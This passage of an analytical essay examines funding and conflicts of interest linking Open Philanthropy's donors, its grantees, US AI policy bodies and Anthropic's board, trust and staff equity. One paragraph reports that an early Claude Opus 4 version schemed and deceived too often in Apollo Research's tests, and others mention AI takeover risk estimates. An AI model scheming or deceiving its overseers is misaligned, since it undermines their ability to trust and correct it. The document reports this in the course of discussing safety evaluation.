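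The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to require licences, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed them because the policy "looks like picking winners". Anthropic had the closest family and board ties to Open Philanthropy of any company, so Clark's opposition is good evidence that there was no plan to win it a licensing law, though it does not show that such a law would have hurt Anthropic.

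Politico had strong evidence that people Open Philanthropy had funded wanted licensing. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*. So did Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose research Open Philanthropy had funded with a 2020 grant.

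RAND replied that its rules keep funders from influencing its findings and that the year's gifts had no bearing on its advice. CSET claimed its research was fully independent, and Levine said that many of the funder's AI policy grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe. These replies address whether the funding changed people's views, but they leave open the likelier possibility that Open Philanthropy chose people who already agreed with it and gave them the means to be heard. In that case, the advice could be entirely sincere, and Congress would still hear one view more often than it would without the funding.

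The claim that all this was hidden is only partly right. Politico got much of its information on placements, including the Blumenthal fellow's previous job at OpenAI, from Horizon's public website, and Open Philanthropy published many of its grants. But Levine would not give the total spent on Horizon fellows, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Alstott had asked the recipients of his proposal to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND said this was because the draft was not final, though Alstott had already sent it to dozens of congressional staff. A senator's office would have known that it had a Horizon fellow, but it may not have known who funded Horizon or what else that donor supported.

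### The AI Safety Institute

The next dispute was about the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the new US AI Safety Institute. In December 2023 Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee warned NIST about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. They objected to the lack of an open competition and to the weak scientific standards of some work in the field. Politico reported that RAND was expected to receive the money. The committee had a Horizon fellow on its own staff that autumn, so a placement did not guarantee favorable treatment for another Open Philanthropy grantee.

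In April 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, appointed Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety. VentureBeat had reported a month earlier, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign because they feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity. Other critics pointed to his public estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover that kills many or most people.

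Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy, and his research centre had received its grants. His supporters could point to his technical record, which includes helping to develop the method of training models on human feedback that made chatbots such as ChatGPT possible. That experience was plainly relevant to his job, which was to design tests of advanced models. His estimate of the risk of disaster is a belief, which is not a conflict of interest under the funder's definition or most government ethics rules. His work at OpenAI and his centre's grants were better reasons for scrutiny.

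More recent worries about the institute's independence concern a different influence, the White House. Staff at the institute's successor have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

### From placement to policy

This evidence shows that Open Philanthropy's money put people in influential places, but it is much harder to show that those people changed a law. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony by Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", yet the 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a licensing law.

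The best evidence of influence comes from Matheny. According to the Washington Examiner, he said at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a White House action due the following week. The head of a think tank has reason to exaggerate its influence, though Matheny had worked in the Biden White House and would have known how it used outside research. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed at the end of October, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It did not require them to obtain a licence, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

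The Examiner looked for similar influence by Horizon's fellows, mainly on limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists favour. Horizon's own profiles credited one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee with "supporting export controls" and another, at the Commerce Department, with researching them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in 2025 to give American buyers priority for the best chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

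A fellow who knows about chips could easily have improved such a bill. But many China hawks in Congress wanted tighter controls for their own reasons, and Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat with whom he agrees on little else, had sent joint letters about the chipmaker Nvidia. Congress left the measure out of that year's final defence bill. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows disagreed about export controls, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI. Horizon said that host offices decide what fellows work on. Neither Politico nor the Examiner compared similar offices with and without a fellow, or traced passages of a bill to a fellow's draft, so their reporting cannot separate the fellows' influence from that of their hosts.

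### From neglecting present harms to obstructing American AI

The academic critics in Politico's 2023 reporting wanted more regulation of AI companies and thought talk of extinction was getting in the way. By late 2025, the most powerful critics wanted less regulation and thought the same talk was holding American companies back. Both groups named the same donors and suspected that the donors' grantees were acting together, and the Examiner reused Stretton's quotation from 2023.

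David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, revived the charge of regulatory capture in October 2025. He accused Clark of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". But Clark had publicly opposed licensing two years earlier. Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Dario Amodei were sincere and that the White House and some rival companies found the accusation convenient.

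A month later Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he said donors had built with $1 billion. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Weiss-Blatt had mapped hundreds of groups that worry about existential risk from AI and traced much of their money to a few donors, of which Open Philanthropy was by far the largest. She concluded that the movement was "a top down one".

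Her map is useful evidence about who pays, and the $1 billion total no longer looks surprising given the funder's own spending on AI in 2026. But a shared donor and vocabulary do not show that hundreds of groups take orders. Sacks's further claim, that the money created the public's distrust, has much weaker support. He compared polls in which 83 per cent of respondents in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides their exposure to American philanthropy. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the donors pay to spread.

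An Open Philanthropy spokesperson answered that technology had greatly improved human life and AI could do the same, but that AI also carried "some unprecedented risks", a view shared by leaders of both parties. Open Philanthropy described the work it supported as nonpartisan. The answer did not address whether one donor should supply so much of a field's money.

The attacks entered official government statements in September 2026, after AI company leaders called for slower development and a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the movement's ideology "pretty dystopian". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the administration said it was concerned the movement's view of safety would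 let China win the AI race. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

The funder's former staff were drawn into the dispute by a memo circulating in the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported that its author accused effective altruism of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "shrimp over families". Under the label "The Anthropic knot", the memo listed Dario and Daniela Amodei and Daniela's marriage to Karnofsky. The marriage is a real conflict of interest, but the author attached it to a list of unpopular beliefs, which made it harder to discuss as a question about grants and disclosure.

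Wang (2026) tried to document the coordination that others had asserted. His October 2026 article in the *Stanford Review*, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, describes a letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two nonprofits helped organise the letter, and a leader of one, Page Hedley, also advised a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. As further evidence, Wang cites Hedley's account on an effective altruism forum and a talk at one of the movement's conferences ten years earlier. These links make it likely that the organisers knew people in the movement, but they do not show that Coefficient Giving asked for the letter. The signatories also had their own reasons to worry about what their employers were building.

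Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, saw the campaign as a way to discredit fears about AI before they led to legislation. If that was the aim, it had not worked by late September, when a poll found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

The movement also had critics on the left. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) criticized it for increasingly giving its money to other effective altruists. Weiss-Blatt, writing from the right, found something similar. Robinson, the funder's former chief of staff, responded to the general criticism by saying that global health had for many years received much more money than AI, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). That may still be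 true of the movement as a whole, but AI safety and related work now receives about half of Coefficient Giving's money.

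## Anthropic: the investment, the board seat and the staff who joined, 2021 to 2026

Anthropic announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021, a few months after Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues left OpenAI to found it. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who funds work on AI risk, led the round, and Moskovitz also invested. Anthropic did not say in the announcement how much each investor put in. Unlike the OpenAI grant, this money bought shares, so Open Philanthropy's main donors now had a financial stake in an AI company's success, though Moskovitz promised to give away any returns.

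Sam Bankman-Fried, another donor to effective altruist causes, also invested through FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he ran. FTX put in $500 million before it collapsed. According to Fortune (2025), its stake was later sold for $884 million to help repay its customers.

### A director, an observer and a trustee

A New York Times article, partly reposted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, describes Moskovitz as a former board observer, who could attend meetings but not vote. Muehlhauser had a full seat. He owned no stake, but he worked for the couple who did, and his grants paid for research on how governments should regulate companies like Anthropic. If a grantee had proposed a law that would cost Anthropic a lot of money, his duties to the company and to the funder would have clashed. No such case is publicly known. His departure from the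 board in May 2024 ended the conflict, though the reason Anthropic gave was that he wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy.

Robinson's seat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust gave less direct but potentially greater influence, because the trust was due to choose most of the board. Anthropic named five trustees in September 2023. The four besides Robinson were Matheny; Christiano; Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell; and Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had long recommended. All five had worked for or advised Open Philanthropy or GiveWell, or had led a beneficiary of either. Matheny left within months to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 for his government job.

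Trustees cannot own shares, which removes the most obvious temptation. But for most of his term Robinson ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, which depended heavily on money from Open Philanthropy, whose donors did own shares. A trust meant to put safety ahead of profit needs people who take AI risk seriously, and in 2023 many of them had some link to Open Philanthropy, but that is a better explanation for one or two such appointments than for five.

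The trust matters more now that Anthropic is a public company. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company created five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public. The founders control a narrow majority of votes on almost everything except the directors whom the trust elects. Outside shareholders therefore have little power to correct a trustee's mistake.

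### Karnofsky's two moves

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment in April 2024. He said that he no longer did much grantmaking and that Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially since he was married to the president of a major AI company. But he also said he would stay on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being.

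At Carnegie, Karnofsky wrote about "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to add safeguards, or to stop, if its models gain a specified dangerous ability. Anthropic had already adopted a policy of this kind. Readers expect disinterested advice about such rules from a think tank, and his wife owned shares in two of the companies that would have to follow them. His argument may have been right, and he had held similar views for years, but the conflict was at least as serious at Carnegie as it had been at Open Philanthropy, where he had stopped making grants.

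In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, where he works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's version of such commitments. It is now clear that he is not a neutral adviser, which is an improvement. But his account of when a company should stop leaves a lot to judgement. Speaking only for himself, he told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that he would not set a fixed capability level for pausing. He would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If its intentions were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve, for instance whether it would persuade governments to act or only make rivals laugh.

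That is a reasonable way to think about a hard decision. But this is also the kind of decision a financial interest can most easily bias, because someone who would lose money from a pause can always find reasons to doubt that it would work. Karnofsky could lose money from a pause through his wife's shares.

### Carlsmith's case for joining

Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 and gave a long public explanation that included many of the arguments against joining. He saw a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's future. He said that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk".

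He went anyway because he thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm. A leading AI company can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as testing safety methods on the newest models and sharing credible evidence of danger. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He was not sure that Anthropic did more good than harm, but he did not think his decision depended on it, since a person can do good work inside an organisation that does harm overall.

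Carlsmith's job was to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He himself raised the objection that the worst danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and that better instructions will not help with those. He gave this objection some weight but still thought the work was worth trying. He also wanted to see an AI company from the inside after years of writing about them.

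Carlsmith also worried that Anthropic was absorbing too many of the people who work on AI safety, and admitted that he was adding to the problem. To protect his freedom to criticise, he agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, which is more generous than most employers' terms. Informal pressure is harder to prevent by agreement, and Carlsmith said he would treat losing his ability to write publicly as a strong reason to leave.

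Readers pressed Carlsmith hardest on his equity. One argued that a person who evaluates Claude's character should not stand to lose huge sums if he concludes that a model is unsafe to train or release. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, but wrote that the money was too much to turn down casually, partly because he could donate it and partly because he cared about his family, his security and his freedom to choose later work. He said he would accept the equity for now and give it up later if his role or the situation changed.

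An Anthropic employee in the same discussion said they barely thought about the value of their shares when arguing internally for costly safety measures. Another reader replied that people are often unaware of what influences them. The employee agreed but thought colleagues' opinions and the wish to keep a good job were much stronger sources of bias. If so, giving up equity would remove only a small part of the bias, though it is the part outsiders can check.

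Equity may even help an employee persuade colleagues to accept a loss, since the employee would share it. But it also makes the employee's warnings look like marketing to the public, many of whom already think AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business.

Carlsmith's plan to reconsider later has a practical weakness because the sacrifice grows just as the decisions become more serious. Shares granted in late 2025 were probably worth several times as much by the time Anthropic listed on the stock market a year later. Carlsmith mentioned a better remedy, paying safety staff the same total amount in cash. That would spare them a large voluntary pay cut and would not leave the decision to each person's conscience.

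### How Anthropic describes its origins

Carlsmith was open about his background, but effective altruists have complained that Anthropic's leaders are less open about theirs. In a *Wired* profile in March 2025, Daniela Amodei said that she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Critics on the movement's forum found this hard to reconcile with her marriage to a co-founder of the movement's largest funder, and with her brother's early pledge to give away part of his income through Giving What We Can, an effective altruist group.

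The company's history supports the critics. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. An investor or legislator told only that the term "effective altruism" is outdated would not learn that the movement supplied the company with early money, staff and trustees. A person can still reject the label honestly, and Berger also distances himself from it.

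### Who holds the shares

In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Levine, now speaking for the couple, declined to tell the *New York Times* which nonprofit. The transfer made Moskovitz's earlier promise much harder to break. It also made the money for future grants, including grants to Anthropic's critics, depend partly on Anthropic's share price.

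In September, the critic Bass (2026) posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He claimed that the Good Ventures Foundation held the stake, which had grown from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later and now made up most of the foundation's portfolio.

The growth is plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, so $500 million would have been about 0.8 per cent of the company. That stake would be worth $7.7 billion once Anthropic's valuation reached about $950 billion, or a somewhat higher valuation if new shares had diluted the stake. Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion in November 2026, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

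Who holds the shares is much less certain. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* summarises the foundation's tax returns only up to June 2024, before the transfer, and does not list individual investments. The foundation then had $7.94 billion in assets. If it had kept all of that and received $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares, the shares would have made up 49 per cent of the total, so "most" would be slightly too strong. The couple also give through other entities, any of which could hold the shares. Private foundations must itemise their investments in their tax returns, so the return for the year to June 2025 should show whether Bass was right.

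The answer affects how much money must be given away, because a private foundation must generally pay out about 5 per cent of its assets each year. On a $7.7 billion stake that would be $385 million, more than a third of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI safety and related work in 2026. If the shares lost half their value, the required payout would fall by about $190 million. Selling them and buying a broad mix of investments would make the payout depend much less on Anthropic's share price, and the stock market listing should eventually make that easier.

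### Evaluators and journalists

Bass cited the stake to attack METR, the nonprofit where Cotra now works. Dario Amodei had proposed METR as an outside evaluator of Anthropic's models. Bass concluded that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll", arguing that METR could not risk harming the company because METR's funders would lose their money if Anthropic failed.

That is literally false. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that it had not accepted payment from leading AI companies for running evaluations. METR says on its website that it is funded by donations, though companies including Anthropic give it free access to their models. Its rules on donors seem to have become stricter. Barnes once said that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, but METR now refuses any gift made by such employees or at their direction.

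However, the rule covers employees of AI companies and does not mention investors, so its wording would not rule out money from Moskovitz and Tuna. METR also has to match AI companies' pay to hire the researchers it needs, so it cannot easily turn down large donors. Bass's post did not include the couple's share of METR's income, which would be needed to judge whether METR depends on them. METR's largest publicly announced gift, about $17 million in 2024, came through the Audacious Project, which the conference organisation TED runs to pool money from many donors.

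Free access also makes METR dependent on the companies that provide it, and this would be true even if METR had no philanthropic donors. A company that dislikes one evaluation can be slower to help with the next.

Epoch AI is a better example of reliance on the funder. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* records a two-year grant of $4.1 million in February 2025. The renewal that Muehlhauser, by then a former Anthropic director, helped recommend in 2026 was more than 16 times as large. But Epoch's best-known conflict of interest involved OpenAI, which had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of difficult mathematics problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this until after OpenAI had announced its results on them.

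Journalism groups face a similar charge. Crozier (2026) made it in the *Washington Examiner* three days after Bass's post, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Crozier and Bass both targeted the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to work in established newsrooms. The paper had raised the subject before, in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied then that fellows and their newsrooms had "complete autonomy", and the centre said it chose fellows for their journalism and understanding of AI, whatever their ideology.

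Crosson answers the charge that donors dictate stories. But a donor can influence what the public hears just by paying for more people to work on a subject, as with the Washington think tanks.

Tarbell's other donors also weaken the idea that it works for Anthropic. When NBC employed a Tarbell fellow, it disclosed that the Future of Life Institute paid part of Tarbell's costs. That institute got most of its wealth from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence, which would stop Anthropic from building what it is trying to build. Tarbell also publishes *Transformer*, a news site about AI. The site's article *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* included an attack by Nathan Leamer, who runs an industry-backed campaign group, on Transformer's own funding, and pointed readers to a full list of the site's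 donors. The list lets readers judge that funding for themselves, which they cannot do with an unnamed nonprofit.

The Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* extended the accusation to effective altruist donors and Anthropic insiders as a class. Only $5.9 billion of its total had been spent, and the other $37.8 billion was promised. The total gives some indication of how rich these people are, but little of what they have done with the money or whether they agree on how to use it.

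### Serving Anthropic, or too close to restrain it

Conservative critics say the network spreads fear of AI because this helps Anthropic, a version of Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. Williams (2026) made nearly the opposite complaint in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in the magazine *AI Frontiers*. He argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that "humanists" should lead instead.

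The two accusations rest on many of the same ties but imply different behaviour. If the network serves Anthropic, its warnings would mainly target rivals or support rules that Anthropic can easily afford to follow. If it is too close to the company, its members would hold back criticism when Anthropic does something dangerous. Criticism of AI companies in general is weak evidence against either charge. The paper Toner co-wrote at CSET in 2023, for instance, criticised OpenAI and compared it unfavourably with Anthropic.

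Criticism of Anthropic itself is better evidence, and some of it has come from groups that Open Philanthropy funded. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic published that advice and released a later version. The same month, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another grantee, publicly criticised Anthropic for weakening a security requirement shortly before the release. Williams's own article is a small counterexample to the idea that Open Philanthropy's money keeps grantees quiet, since it appeared in *AI Frontiers*, which belongs to the Center for AI Safety, also a past grantee.

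These cases show that grantees can criticise Anthropic, but they don't show how often others decide not to. Some effective altruists compare the problem to a drug company that pays for the institute testing its drugs. The researchers may be honest and the drugs may work, but the institute becomes less able to say that a drug has failed, and nobody notices until a drug fails. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic doesn't control Coefficient Giving's grants, but the donors, like the drug company, have a financial interest in favourable findings.

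Moskovitz's own statement is harder to reconcile with either accusation. On the day of the listing, he told the *New York Times* that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Someone trying to raise the value of the stake would hardly have called for a slowdown that day. But a statement alone is weak evidence, and he did not say that the nonprofit would sell its shares or use them to put pressure on the company.

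Others who worry about AI risk have broken with Anthropic more sharply, and are hard to see as part of a campaign on its behalf. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". More than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. Anthropic replied that it was still trying to show that a company could build AI carefully and succeed commercially.

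Berger's efforts to find new donors could reduce the funder's reliance on Moskovitz and Tuna, but much of the new money for AI safety may come from Anthropic too. Pollard reported that its seven founders had promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, or 56 times what Coefficient Giving expected to give in 2026. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and many of its employees will be able to sell or donate most of their shares from spring 2027.
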